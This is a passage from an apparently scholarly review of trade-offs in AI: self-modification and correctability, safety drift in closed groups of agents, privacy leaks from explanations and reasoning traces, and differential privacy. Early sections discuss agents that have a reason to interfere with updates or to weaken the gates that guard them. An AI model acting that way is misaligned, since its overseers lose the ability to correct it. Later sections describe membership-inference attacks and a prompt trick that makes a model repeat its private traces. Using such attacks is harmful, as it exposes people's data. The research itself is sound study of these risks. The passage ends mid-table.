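The argument is about changes that an agent chooses, and most training involves no such choice. For example, Cursor's training procedure calculates Composer's new weights; Composer does not choose them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise distinguishes changes that are part of an agent's definition from actions the agent chooses to maximise utility. Everitt and colleagues also do not count standard reinforcement learning (training by reward) as self-modification. The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, but its rule for learning from experience stays fixed.

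The argument also depends on the agent having a stable goal by which it evaluates the future. Training by feedback makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the reward is part of the training procedure and need not become the model's own goal. Composer's habit of issuing invalid commands, for instance, did not require a plan to protect a goal. A trained model may have many partly conflicting tendencies, and might defend one of them in one conversation and accept its removal in the next.

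Some agents come closer to meeting the premises. An agent that edits its own memory or workflow chooses its updates much as in the theorem, and it can read the text it is about to change. An agent with written instructions also has an explicit goal for as long as the task lasts. If it learns during the task that an update will stop it from finishing, it has a reason to interfere with the update, as Omohundro described. Only experiments can show how often trained models act on such a reason. The poor fit with the theorem is little reassurance, because agents that do not meet its sufficient conditions for keeping their goals may keep them anyway.

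### When self-chosen changes undermine learning

An agent could also become hard to correct without having any goal to protect. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*) examines how changes an agent makes to itself can look useful but destroy its ability to learn reliably from examples.

In one example, an agent learns to sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups, using the sign of a polynomial. It may switch to a polynomial of higher degree whenever this raises its utility. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different numbers, even random ones, so a perfect score on those 20 numbers is no evidence that the agent will label the next one correctly. The VC dimension of a family of rules, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of examples that the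 rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree 19 or less, it is 20.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that reliable learning is possible if and only if the family of all rules the agent could ever reach through its own changes has a finite VC dimension. Learning is reliable if, for any required accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough whatever the source of the data. Limiting the VC dimension at each step is not enough. A family that contains a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, but if an agent can move from one such family to another without limit, the combined family may have an infinite VC dimension.

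Their most alarming conclusion is that rational self-change can make a learnable task unlearnable. This requires two further assumptions. The agent must always be able to increase its capacity without fitting the existing examples any worse, and its utility must include a bonus for capacity itself. The bonus matters more, because it rewards every increase, so the agent never stops. An agent rewarded only for fitting the same 20 numbers better would stop at degree 19 at the latest, since it cannot improve on a perfect fit. Few designers would reward capacity for its own sake, although a reward for acquiring new tools might come close. Wang, Dorchen and Jin reply that an agent can lose the guarantee without a bonus if nothing caps its growth. They are right, but this shows only that the loss can happen.

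Losing the guarantee is also less serious than losing the ability to learn. The guarantee covers even the worst source of data, and the paper acknowledges that modern networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts. By a weaker textbook standard, an agent can still learn from the family of all polynomials, but the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the right answer is, so nobody can state it in advance.

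The proposed remedy is to accept a change only if it passes two gates. The first is a cap, which requires the new rules to belong to a fixed family with a VC dimension of at most K. The second requires the error on n separate validation examples to fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the real improvement the designers want from each change, and ε allows for chance:

ε ≈ √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

δ is the accepted risk that this allowance is too small. Take K = 10, n = 10,000, δ = 5% and τ = 1 percentage point, and treat the formula as exact. Then ε is about 3.6 points, so the measured error must fall by 8.2 points. Each accepted change very probably lowers the true error by at least one point. An agent that starts at 30% error, when the best possible is 10%, can therefore accept at most 20 changes.

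These gates would be useless for a large language model, whose capacity is probably in the billions. If K and n are both one billion, ε is about 1, and the error would have to fall by more than 200 percentage points. The paper leaves how to measure capacity in practice as an open problem.

The conclusion no longer holds if outside correction takes the form of a cap that the agent cannot alter. Wang, Dorchen and Jin stress that an agent able to edit the gates may have a reason to weaken them, and they do not claim to have solved how to guard them. Correction that comes later may be less effective. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that safety training depends on the agent's ability to learn from a limited number of corrections, so feedback may stop working once self-modification has damaged that ability. This concern is reasonable, but an agent without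 a worst-case guarantee may still respond well to feedback. Developers can also restore the baseline version, which does not require the altered agent to learn anything.

### Must safety decay in closed groups of agents?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a group of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from human correction and stay safe all at the same time. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

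In this model, the agents produce N texts each round, may filter them by their own criteria, and then retrain on the result. Isolation means that the group's next state depends only on its present one, with no new information about what people consider safe. A standard result in information theory then implies that the group's information about human safety standards cannot increase. It could still stay the same, so the claim that safety must decay needs a further argument.

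That argument starts from the fact that a limited sample can miss rare behaviour. If a safe response makes up a fraction p of what the agents write, the chance that it is absent from N texts is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a response that occurs once in 10,000 texts, that chance is 37% when the agents retrain on 10,000 texts and about 0.005% when they retrain on 100,000.

The next assumption is that if neither the response nor anything in its "neighbourhood" appears in the data, retraining makes the response less likely by at least a fixed proportion on average, apart from a small remainder. The theorem is that once an important kind of safe behaviour and its neighbourhood are this rare, the behaviour is under systematic pressure to decay, and the group's output moves further from the human standard.

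How often the assumption applies depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose the rare behaviour is refusing to explain how to make a particular poison. If only refusals about that poison count as neighbours, the data will often contain none, and the refusal will fade. If refusals of other dangerous requests also help to maintain it, the data will nearly always contain some, and the assumption will rarely apply. The broader neighbourhood is at least plausible, because language models often generalise from one case to similar ones, but Wang, Li and colleagues do not measure the neighbourhood's size.

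The theorem is also much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that the combination is impossible. It applies only after safe behaviour has become rare, and the corollary describes what "typically" happens. The paper's measure of declining safety includes a loss of variety among safe responses. By this measure, agents that answered every message with the same refusal would have moved far from the human standard, although they would be useless rather than dangerous. The paper compares the decline in safety to the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder increases in a closed physical system. This is only an analogy, because a computer can store an exact copy of a model for as long as it has power and working disks.

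In the experiments, two closed groups became easier to manipulate into harmful answers over 20 rounds, which fits the prediction but does not show that decay is inevitable. The evidence from Moltbook is weaker because it consists of selected conversations, with no measurement of the same agents before and after a change. Moltbook is also, according to the abstract, an "open-ended" community, unlike the two closed systems.

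The conclusion depends on the assumption that the agents are isolated, so it no longer follows if they are corrected from outside. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest having fixed rules or human reviewers filter the texts before the agents retrain on them, or adding data from the outside world. They also suggest regularly comparing the agents with the original model and restoring an earlier version if they differ too much from it.

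This last remedy suggests that the decay comes from lacking a fixed reference rather than from isolation itself. A stored copy of the original model contains no new information from people, so a group could use it to detect and reverse drift while remaining isolated. However, restoring the copy discards improvements made in the meantime, and the copy offers little guidance on situations that its developers never considered.

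## Experiments on transparency and privacy

An explanation can harm privacy because it reveals information about the model, and through it about the records the model was trained on. Most experiments on this conflict measure what an attacker learns from the explanations of a fixed model. They indicate what a self-adjusting system would expose if an update made its explanations more detailed, but not how often such updates happen.

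### How a gradient explanation reveals membership

Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. For each input, such as income or debt, a gradient explanation shows how steeply the estimate would rise or fall if that input increased slightly.

Training moves the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from yes to no, away from the training records, which makes the model confident about them. Far from the boundary, a small change in any input barely affects the estimate, so all the gradients are close to zero. Records that weren't used in training are more often near the boundary, and some of their gradients are large.

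Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, turned this difference into a membership inference attack. The attacker submits a person's record, receives an explanation made up of n numbers φ₁ to φₙ, and calculates how widely they vary around their mean μ:

Var(φ) = (φ₁ − μ)² + … + (φₙ − μ)²

The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the variance of its explanation is at or below a threshold τ. In an invented example with τ = 0.5, the attacker would guess that a record with the explanation (0.1, −0.1, 0) was in the training data, because the variance is 0.02, and that a record with the explanation (0.9, −0.6, 0.3) was not, because the variance is 1.14.

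The attacker finds a good threshold by training a "shadow model", an imitation of the target, on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into the imitation, so they can easily find the threshold that best separates those records from others. With three shadow models, the attack was nearly as accurate as with the best possible threshold.

Shokri and colleagues ran 100 attacks on neural networks for each of six datasets. Half of the records in each test were members.

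| Dataset | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on unseen records | Did the gradient attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' purchases | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs in 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The gap between the two accuracy columns shows overfitting, meaning the model learned individual training records instead of general patterns. The models of diabetic patients and census incomes hardly overfitted, so an attacker had little to detect. The photograph models overfitted badly, but gradients differ so much between pictures that membership in the training set made no visible difference to the variance. On the datasets where the attack worked, longer training made it more accurate. A system that keeps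 retraining on the same records could therefore become more vulnerable to the attack without any change to its explanations.

SmoothGrad and LIME explanations gave the attacker no advantage over guessing in these tests. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple model to the target model's outputs near the input. The evidence on LIME is thin, however. LIME is slow, so Shokri and colleagues tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records, and the ordinary gradient attack also failed on the purchase data in that setting.

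They also suspect that the two methods are safe because their explanations are not fully faithful to the model. Both methods rely on altered inputs that may resemble no real record, so the explanation partly describes how the model behaves in cases that never arise. If the model has memorised someone's record, a faithful explanation should reflect that.

An attacker who knew the correct answer for a record and could see how far the model's prediction was from it gained nothing from the explanation. The explanation helps an attacker most when the service otherwise releases only a yes or no. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue that researchers should always compare the same attacker with and without the explanation. Many studies change something else at the same time. In one, by Liu and colleagues, the attack also queried the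 model about many altered copies of each picture, and a version of the attack without explanations was already much stronger than older attacks.

### Explanations made from records

An example-based explanation justifies a model's answer by showing the training records that influenced it most. A bank might tell an applicant that its decision rested mainly on the records of five earlier customers. A record's influence is how much the model's error on the applicant's case changes when developers retrain the model without that record.

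The explanation consists of private data, so an attacker can find out whether a person was in the training data without statistical inference. The attacker submits the person's record and checks whether it is among the examples returned. A training record is likely to appear there because it tends to strongly influence the model's answer about that same record. If the record is returned, the person was certainly in the training data.

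Shokri and colleagues tested this on simple models trained on about 2,000 records each. When each explanation showed five examples, 21% of the census records appeared in their own explanations, as did 24% of a set of dog and fish pictures and 63% of the diabetic patients' records. Unusual records were often at greater risk. Birds made up 0.6% of the pictures, and 84% of the bird pictures appeared in their own explanations, as did the records of every patient under ten. But rarity did not always increase the risk. Only 1% of the census records of people under 20 appeared, and 16% of those of Black people.

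An attacker who starts with no records can still collect them. Shokri and colleagues designed an algorithm that steers each new query towards cases that the records already found do not influence, so that other records must appear. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training pictures, but less than 5% of the census and patient records. Submitting each recovered record as the next query worked better for those two types of data.

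A bank could avoid this leak by showing invented customers, or real ones who had agreed to it. Applicants who only want to understand what a successful application looks like would lose little, so for them the conflict between transparency and privacy is an avoidable side effect. For an investigator who wants to know which records caused a bad decision, it is a real trade-off, because the substitutes would not provide that information.

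### Counterfactual explanations and private training

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed a decision. For instance, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debt had been £2,000 lower. The size of the change indicates how far the applicant is from the decision boundary, and training records tend to be further from it than other records.

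*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of counterfactuals on an attack against a model that predicts from brain-activity readings whether a person's eyes are open. The attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% with them. The counterfactuals helped the attacker find more members, but precision, the share of records labelled as members that really were members, rose only from 70% to 71%.

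They then retrained the model with differential privacy, which limits each record's effect on the weights and adds noise. At ε = 3, the attack's accuracy was 27% without counterfactuals and 79% with them. This difference is misleading, because an attacker who is right 27% of the time on a yes-or-no question could be right 73% of the time by reversing every guess. The rise from 58% to 77% without differential privacy is better evidence that counterfactuals leak information.

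The protection was also incomplete, because the noise covered the training of the model but not the program that generated the counterfactuals, which was built from the same private data. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an explanation calculated only from a privately trained model cannot weaken the model's guarantee, but one that also uses private records needs separate protection. A developer who counts only the model's ε may therefore promise users more privacy than the service provides.

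Private training lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 87% at ε = 3 and to 82% at ε = 1. On a second task, identifying a building from Wi-Fi signals, accuracy fell from 100% to 40% at ε = 1. The counterfactuals got only slightly worse, as the changes they suggested remained about as small and as few. Private training therefore affected users mainly by giving them more wrong answers, which may harm some groups more than others.

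The risk also varies widely between datasets. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack on credit data that used the distance to the counterfactual and correctly identified 5.13% of the members while misclassifying 1% of non-members. In several tests on census and diabetes data, the same kind of attack did little better than guessing.

### Who receives the explanation

An explanation can also reveal the record it explains, whether or not that record was in the training data. Shapley values, a popular kind of explanation, divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a simple credit model adds 2 points for every £1,000 of income, and the average applicant earns £30,000. If a report shows that someone's income added 20 points more than the average applicant's, anyone who knows the model can work out that the person earns £40,000.

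Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof that this recovery is exact for linear models with exact Shapley values. For more complicated models the attacker gets only an estimate, though researchers have demonstrated such attacks on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Differentially private training doesn't prevent these attacks, because it protects the people in the training data, not the person using the service.

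The applicant already knows their own income, so including it in the report becomes harmful when someone else obtains the report. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways an attacker can obtain an explanation, each of which calls for different controls.

| How the attacker gets the explanation | Who can do this | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it with an answer | Any user | Less detailed explanations, limits on queries |
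| The attacker reconstructs it from the model's answers | Any user, even if the service offers no explanations | Protecting the answers themselves |
| Someone shares, leaks or steals another person's report | Whoever obtains the report | Access controls, encryption, early deletion |
| The attacker has inside access to the model and its data | Developers, auditors and intruders | Narrow access rights |
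| The company publishes a simplified copy of the model | Everyone, permanently | Privacy tests before publication |

Whether an explanation goes to an auditor or the public matters a great deal. An auditor who investigates discrimination may need to see the five customers behind a refusal, and the bank can require confidentiality and record what the auditor looked at. If the bank showed the same five customers in its public app, it could not control what anyone did with the information. A leak is therefore often a reason to restrict who sees an explanation rather than to abolish it. Restricting access makes the model somewhat less transparent to the public, because applicants then have to trust the auditor's account of it.

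### Noise and its cost to faithfulness

Another defence is to make the explanation less revealing. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 explanation methods for image classifiers. It measured leakage as the share of members an attack can identify while misidentifying only one non-member in 1,000 as a member. This is a better guide to the danger than average accuracy. In the comparison, an attack in the style of Shokri and colleagues was right about 60% of the time on one set of photographs, but identified no more than 0.3% of the members at this stricter standard.

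On the same photographs, their own attack identified far more members, 10.38% from SmoothGrad explanations and 10.26% from LIME, the two methods that had seemed safe in 2019. These figures assume that the attacker already has some of the training records. Without those records, the attack still identified 5.72% from SmoothGrad and 4.6% from LIME.

To protect gradient explanations, Ben Hmida and colleagues cut off extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME, they searched for settings that leaked less. They report that leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost on average at most 3.3% of their usefulness. For LIME on those photographs, the share of members identified fell from 10.26% to 0.12%.

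The small loss of usefulness is doubtful because "usefulness" here means stability, meaning how little the explanation changes when someone slightly alters the input. An explanation that was always blank would be perfectly stable but uninformative. In one test on traffic-sign pictures, adding only random noise improved the stability score of a gradient explanation by 88% without making the explanation more informative. Ben Hmida and colleagues considered measuring faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's actual behaviour, but rejected the measure because its values differed wildly between methods. The loss of faithfulness is therefore unknown and may be much larger than 3.3%.

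The size of the original leak is also uncertain. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained their attack with non-members drawn from a different kind of data than the members. When they used the same kind of data for both, the attack identified at most 0.52% of members. Some of the original attack's success may therefore come from telling two kinds of images apart, which is easier than detecting membership.

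The protection also has no mathematical guarantee. The researchers chose the settings that worked best against their own attack, and an attacker may use a different one. Oksuz and colleagues warn, for example, that an attacker can request many noisy explanations and average them. They describe a defence called MemGuard, which alters a model's confidence scores but not its explanations. With MemGuard in place, attacks that used the explanations still ranked a random member above a random outsider at least 87% of the time.

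### Reasoning traces

Many language models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Users and auditors read traces to understand how the model reached its answer, although a trace is not always an accurate account. Traces can also expose private facts, usually from the user's own request or files, whereas gradient explanations can expose facts from the training data.

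Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested 13 openly available models as personal assistants. Each of the 4,160 prompts in the main test contained an invented user profile with 26 items, such as name, age and health conditions. The prompt also described a task, such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment, and asked for one of the items. The right response depends on the task, since a doctor needs the user's age and a restaurant does not. Green and colleagues scored each model on how often it shared items when appropriate and withheld them when not.

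Reasoning usually made the assistants more useful, but did not reliably make them better at protecting private information. All four reasoning models built on Qwen 2.5 32B disclosed more in this test than the base model did, and the worst scored 27 percentage points lower on privacy.

The effect of longer reasoning is clearer, because Green and colleagues varied its length within the same model. They set a fixed number of reasoning tokens for three models, inserting a phrase such as "But, wait" when a model tried to stop early and cutting it off at the limit. As the limit rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy score of the final answers rose by 9.85 points on average, but the share of reasoning traces that contained private data also rose, by 12.35 points. The extra reasoning made the models more cautious about sharing anything, including items the task required, and the usefulness of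 two of the three models fell by 7.8 and 3.5 points.

Whether longer reasoning protects the user therefore depends on who can read the trace. If only the user sees it, it repeats what they already know, and the restaurant receives a more discreet answer. If the restaurant's software also receives the trace, the user may be worse off than with a shorter one. Testing only the final answers would show an improvement in both cases.

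The prompts told the models to replace private data in their reasoning with placeholders, such as a marker for the user's age. Across eight reasoning models, placeholders appeared in only 0.24% to 5.37% of traces, while actual private data appeared in 19% to 78%. Green and colleagues read 100 of the leaking traces. In about three quarters of the cases they labelled, the model had simply written down the private detail it was asked about.

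Text from the trace also reached the answer. On average, the models kept reasoning past the point where the answer should have begun in 5.55% of their outputs, and one model did so in 26.4%. Green and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could ask for the trace, by adding an instruction to the prompt that told the model to repeat any earlier text that began like reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one private item that a similar attack on the prompt itself had not.

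The study has limits. It used artificial profiles, relied on another language model to judge what counted as a leak, and mainly tested single questions instead of long tasks. It also left out commercial models whose makers hide the traces. But the gap between the placeholder instruction and the models' behaviour is too large for judging errors to explain.

A trace might also expose training data. A model may reason more fluently or confidently about a problem it has trained on, and a trace would give a membership inference attack more text in which to detect this than a short answer would. The size of this risk is unclear. Oksuz and colleagues found few mature privacy attacks on text explanations, and the results for images and tabular data may not carry over to text.

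### Defences for the trace

Green and colleagues let the model finish reasoning, replaced every private item in the trace with a placeholder, and had the model write its answer from the cleaned trace. Across eight models, usefulness fell by 8.13 points on average, and the privacy of the answers rose by 3.13 points.

The conflict between privacy and usefulness is evidently more severe for some models than for others, which the averages hide. One model gained 10 points of privacy and lost 3 points of usefulness, while another gained 4 and lost 15. DeepSeek-R1 became slightly more useful, with no change in the privacy of its answers. The 3.13-point gain also understates the benefit, because it covers only the answers and the trace also became much safer to share. However, the cleaning program has to read the private trace, so running it on another company's computers sends the trace to a new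 recipient.

Hiding the trace is simpler and does not reduce the model's accuracy. It prevents users and the businesses they deal with from reading the trace directly, but the provider may still keep a copy, and some reasoning may still appear in the answers. The main drawback is for people who use traces to check the model. A customer who is wrongly refused would no longer see that the assistant had confused two accounts. The provider could let auditors see the full traces under a duty of confidentiality, which would preserve some oversight without publishing the user's medical history.

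A summary is a compromise between transparency and privacy. For example, it can show the customer that the assistant compared two accounts without revealing either account number. But the program that writes the summary may include a private detail or omit an important mistake, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of summaries with the full traces.

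Developers could also train models to follow instructions when writing the trace. Green and colleagues call for methods that protect the reasoning as well as the answer, and training is a natural candidate because instructions alone achieved so little. If it worked, the private data would never appear in the trace, and it would matter less who read or stored it. But the cleaning experiment suggests that the model might then reason less well. For example, a model that writes a placeholder for the user's age has a harder time working out whether the user qualifies for a pensioner's discount. Such training could also teach the model to use private facts without writing them down. An auditor checking whether the assistant had treated someone differently because of an illness would then find no sign of it in the trace.

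### Comparing versions and extracting memories

Updating a model creates leaks that a single version doesn't have. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2020) that comparing a language model before and after an update can reveal a surprising amount about how the training data changed. They score a phrase by adding up how much the update raised the probability of each successive word.

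Suppose a clinic's chatbot retrains overnight on the day's conversations, one of which mentions a patient's unusual diagnosis. In this invented example, the old version gives the last three words of the sentence that mentions it probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and the new version gives them 0.20, 0.70 and 0.90, a total increase of 1.72. For a stock phrase such as "thank you for calling", the probabilities are high in both versions, so the increase is close to zero. An attacker who compares the two versions could therefore pick out the memorised diagnosis, which would be hard to tell from ordinary phrases using the new version alone.

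This attack requires access to both versions, or saved answers from the old one. It works best if the service reveals probabilities, since an attacker who sees only text would have to estimate them from many samples. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer gives users many pairs of versions to compare, but each update draws on billions of tokens, so any one session is a tiny part of it. A personal assistant that retrains on one family's messages leaves them more exposed, because the update contains no one else's data. Waiting until more people's data has accumulated would reduce the risk but slow improvement.

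The comparison can also work in reverse. If someone asks a company to delete their record and the company retrains its model without it, the phrases that become less probable may reveal what the record contained.

An agent's memory is easier to attack, because the agent puts the stored text into the model's prompt, where the model can copy it word for word. The user profiles in *Leaky Thoughts* were also in the prompt, and Green and colleagues extracted private items by simply asking the model to repeat earlier text. If several customers share one agent and one memory, one customer could use the same kind of request to get another's details. Giving each customer a separate memory would prevent this, but the agent could no longer use what it learned from one customer to help the next.

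Memory can also make a brief exposure last. Many self-adjusting agents learn from records of their past tasks, and those records may include reasoning traces. If an agent saves a trace that mentions a user's illness, the illness may appear in the prompt whenever the agent retrieves that memory for a later task. However, a company can find and delete a memory far more easily than it can remove a fact from a model's weights.

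### How privacy loss accumulates

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn, even by comparing versions of a model, but repeated updates weaken the limit. Suppose a system retrains daily for a year on the same people's records, and each update satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1. Under basic composition, which adds the losses, the total for 365 updates is ε = 36.5.

A more refined rule, advanced composition, takes into account that the losses from many updates are unlikely all to point in the same direction. For k updates it gives

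ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

where δ is a small added allowance for results that exceed the limit. With k = 365, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is about 9.2 and the second about 3.8, so the total is about 13.0.

That is much less than 36.5, but still a very weak guarantee. At ε = 13, the probability of a result can change by a factor of more than 400,000. Keeping the total for the year at 1 would limit each update to an ε of about 0.01 under advanced composition, or 0.0027 under basic composition. A smaller ε requires more noise or more data, so frequent updates would reduce accuracy.

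These totals are upper limits on privacy loss. A real attacker may learn very little from a system with a total ε of 13, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large leak.

The total privacy loss also depends on how often the system uses the same person's records. If each daily update used only records from first-time customers, each person's loss would stay at 0.1 for the whole year. For a customer whose records went into 12 updates, the total would be 1.2 under basic composition. Advanced composition would give about 1.8, because it helps only when there are many updates, and developers can use whichever bound is lower. A developer could reduce the total by limiting how many updates each record may enter, though the system would then learn less from its most regular users.

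Restoring the baseline version removes the later updates from the system in use, but it does not reduce the total, because anyone who saved the answers, explanations or weights of the later versions still has them.

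## Experiments and comparisons on other pairs of properties

Private training makes a model less accurate, and most of the loss usually falls on people with unusual records. Researchers have measured this conflict between privacy and fairness, and several others, by training similar models in different ways and comparing the results. As in the experiments on explanations, people made the changes, not a self-adjusting system.

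### Private training and rare groups

DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, limits how much each record can change the weights. For each record in a small batch, it calculates a gradient, which here means the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the model's error on that record. Records the model gets badly wrong have large gradients, so in ordinary training they have more influence until the model has learned them.

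DP-SGD first "clips" each gradient g to a maximum length C:

clipped g = g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. If C is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to 1, while a gradient of length 0.5 stays the same. The program then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total. Clipping limits how much any one record can contribute, and the noise obscures that contribution.

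Suppose a batch contains 250 records from a common group, each with a gradient of length 0.5, and two from a rare group, each with a gradient of length 4. If the gradients within each group all point the same way, they add up to 125 for the common group and 8 for the rare one. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 doesn't change the common group's total but reduces the rare group's from 8 to 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 is then less than 1% of the common group's total and 40% of the rare group's.

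Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured how differentially private training affects a model that reads handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. With ordinary training, the model correctly classified about 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With private training at an ε of about 6.2, it correctly classified about 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s, so the gap grew from 2 percentage points to 21.

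The large loss of accuracy on the 8s required both clipping and noise; with either one alone, accuracy was 93%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that unclipped gradients for the 8s are large enough to outweigh the noise, and that without noise even clipped gradients can slowly adjust weights the other digits do not affect. With both, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of 110 after 60 passes through the data, and clipping a gradient of that length to 1 removes over 99% of it. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, a retitled version of the review cited earlier, calls uneven clipping the primary source of the disparity, but this experiment suggests that clipping lowers accuracy mainly when combined with noise. Developers can't drop either, because the privacy guarantee depends on both.

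A test of average accuracy could easily miss the damage. In the training data, 0.9% of the images were 8s. If 8s were equally rare among users' digits, and the other digits had results like those for the 2s, average accuracy would fall by only about 1.2 points.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in tasks that involve people. They trained a model to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned people. In a test on tweets, it also reduced accuracy more for those in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 examples. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because private training worked so poorly on the original task that the researchers added an emoji hinting at the answer to 90% of the tweets.

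Rarity in the training data is not the only reason a group loses accuracy under private training. In a test on sorting pictures of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles although the training data contained relatively few of them. In another test, on people's ages, the groups that lost the most accuracy were those for which the ordinary model was already less accurate. Developers therefore can't predict which groups will lose accuracy just by counting records, and have to measure accuracy for each group.

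It is unclear how much of the gap is unavoidable. Training for longer did not close it, and larger batches narrowed it only by weakening the privacy guarantee. Developers often handle imbalanced data by showing the model the rare records more often, but they can't simply add this to DP-SGD because it gives each of those records more influence than the guarantee allows. Collecting more records from the rare group should help, since accuracy on the 8s depended on how many there were. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) looks for ways to prevent the gap by changing private training.

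### Adversarial training and privacy

Training a model to resist attacks on its accuracy can make it reveal more about its training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model answer wrongly, such as a photograph with changes too small for people to notice. In adversarial training, the program searches for the most damaging small change to each training record and teaches the model to answer correctly despite that change.

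Training for robustness aims to make a model give the same answer everywhere in a small region around any input. But it can only enforce this around the training records, so each record has more influence on the model than in ordinary training. If the model resists small changes to training records much better than small changes to new ones, an attacker can use the difference to infer whether a record was in the training set, which is called membership inference.

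*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) shows that a model trained to resist adversarial examples can reveal which pictures it was trained on. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After adversarial training, one model correctly classified altered versions of 96% of the training pictures but only 47% of unseen ones. An attacker could therefore alter a picture and guess that it was in the training set if the model still classified it correctly. If half the pictures tested were training pictures, the attacker would be right about 75% of the time, by correctly identifying 96% of the training pictures and 53% of the others. Song and colleagues based their guesses on the model's confidence in the right answer instead, and were right 75.7% of the time.

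They tested six defences. Three train the model on adversarial examples, and the other three, called "verifiable", train it using a calculated upper limit on the harm that any small change could do. The table shows each model's accuracy under whichever of their main attacks was most successful against it.

| Training | Faces | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
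| Three defences using adversarial examples | 64.1–68.8% | 58.8–64.5% | 67.1–75.7% |
| Three verifiable defences | 64.5–76.1% | 50.6–52.7% | Not tested on the full set |

Song and colleagues' conclusion that all six defences make models more vulnerable, which Cresswell repeats, holds for faces but not for clothing pictures. On clothing pictures, the verifiable defences made the attack less accurate, probably because the models had not learned their training data well. They were right about only 75% to 90% of the training pictures, so there was little for an attacker to detect. In support of this explanation, Song and colleagues trained a model with one of the verifiable defences on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which it could learn more easily. The attack was then up to 78.5% accurate, compared with 71.5% with ordinary training.

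The best evidence for a conflict comes from varying the strength of one defence while keeping the model's design the same. When adversarial training allowed each pixel's brightness to change by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale, the attack was right 66.5% of the time. This rose to 72.4% at 4 steps and 75.7% at 8.

Even so, the first models were not on the Pareto frontier. Song and colleagues added a training term that made the model process altered and unaltered pictures more similarly. On faces, accuracy on altered versions of unseen pictures rose from 77.6% to 88.5%, and the attack's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%. Both robustness and privacy improved, although the model still leaked more than one with ordinary training.

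On clothing pictures, the modified defence reduced the attack's success rate to 51.5%, below the 57.1% for ordinary training. The resulting model was also much more robust than the ordinary one, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.0% instead of 92.2%. A developer who measured only privacy and robustness would have missed this trade-off.

Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict between privacy and robustness is fundamental. They see no direct tension between the two goals, because a model that was as robust to changes in new pictures as to changes in training pictures would not give an attacker this advantage. But the methods they tested did not produce such a model.

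Song and colleagues also assumed a well-informed attacker. They used the confidence threshold that gave the best results, but a real attacker would have to estimate that threshold. They reported average accuracy rather than the stricter measure that *DeepLeak* later used.

### Preference training across properties

Developers often train language models on people's preferences between pairs of responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because people judge each response as a whole, this training can change many properties at once. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested five of these properties on four open models with 1.4 billion to 7 billion weights.

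Li and colleagues used about 100,000 examples from a public dataset made by Anthropic, each consisting of a prompt, the response that people preferred and the one they rejected. In the first stage, imitation, each model learned to reproduce the preferred responses. In the second stage, comparison, it learned to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. They ran the second stage with two standard algorithms and averaged the results.

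| Property | What the test measured | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
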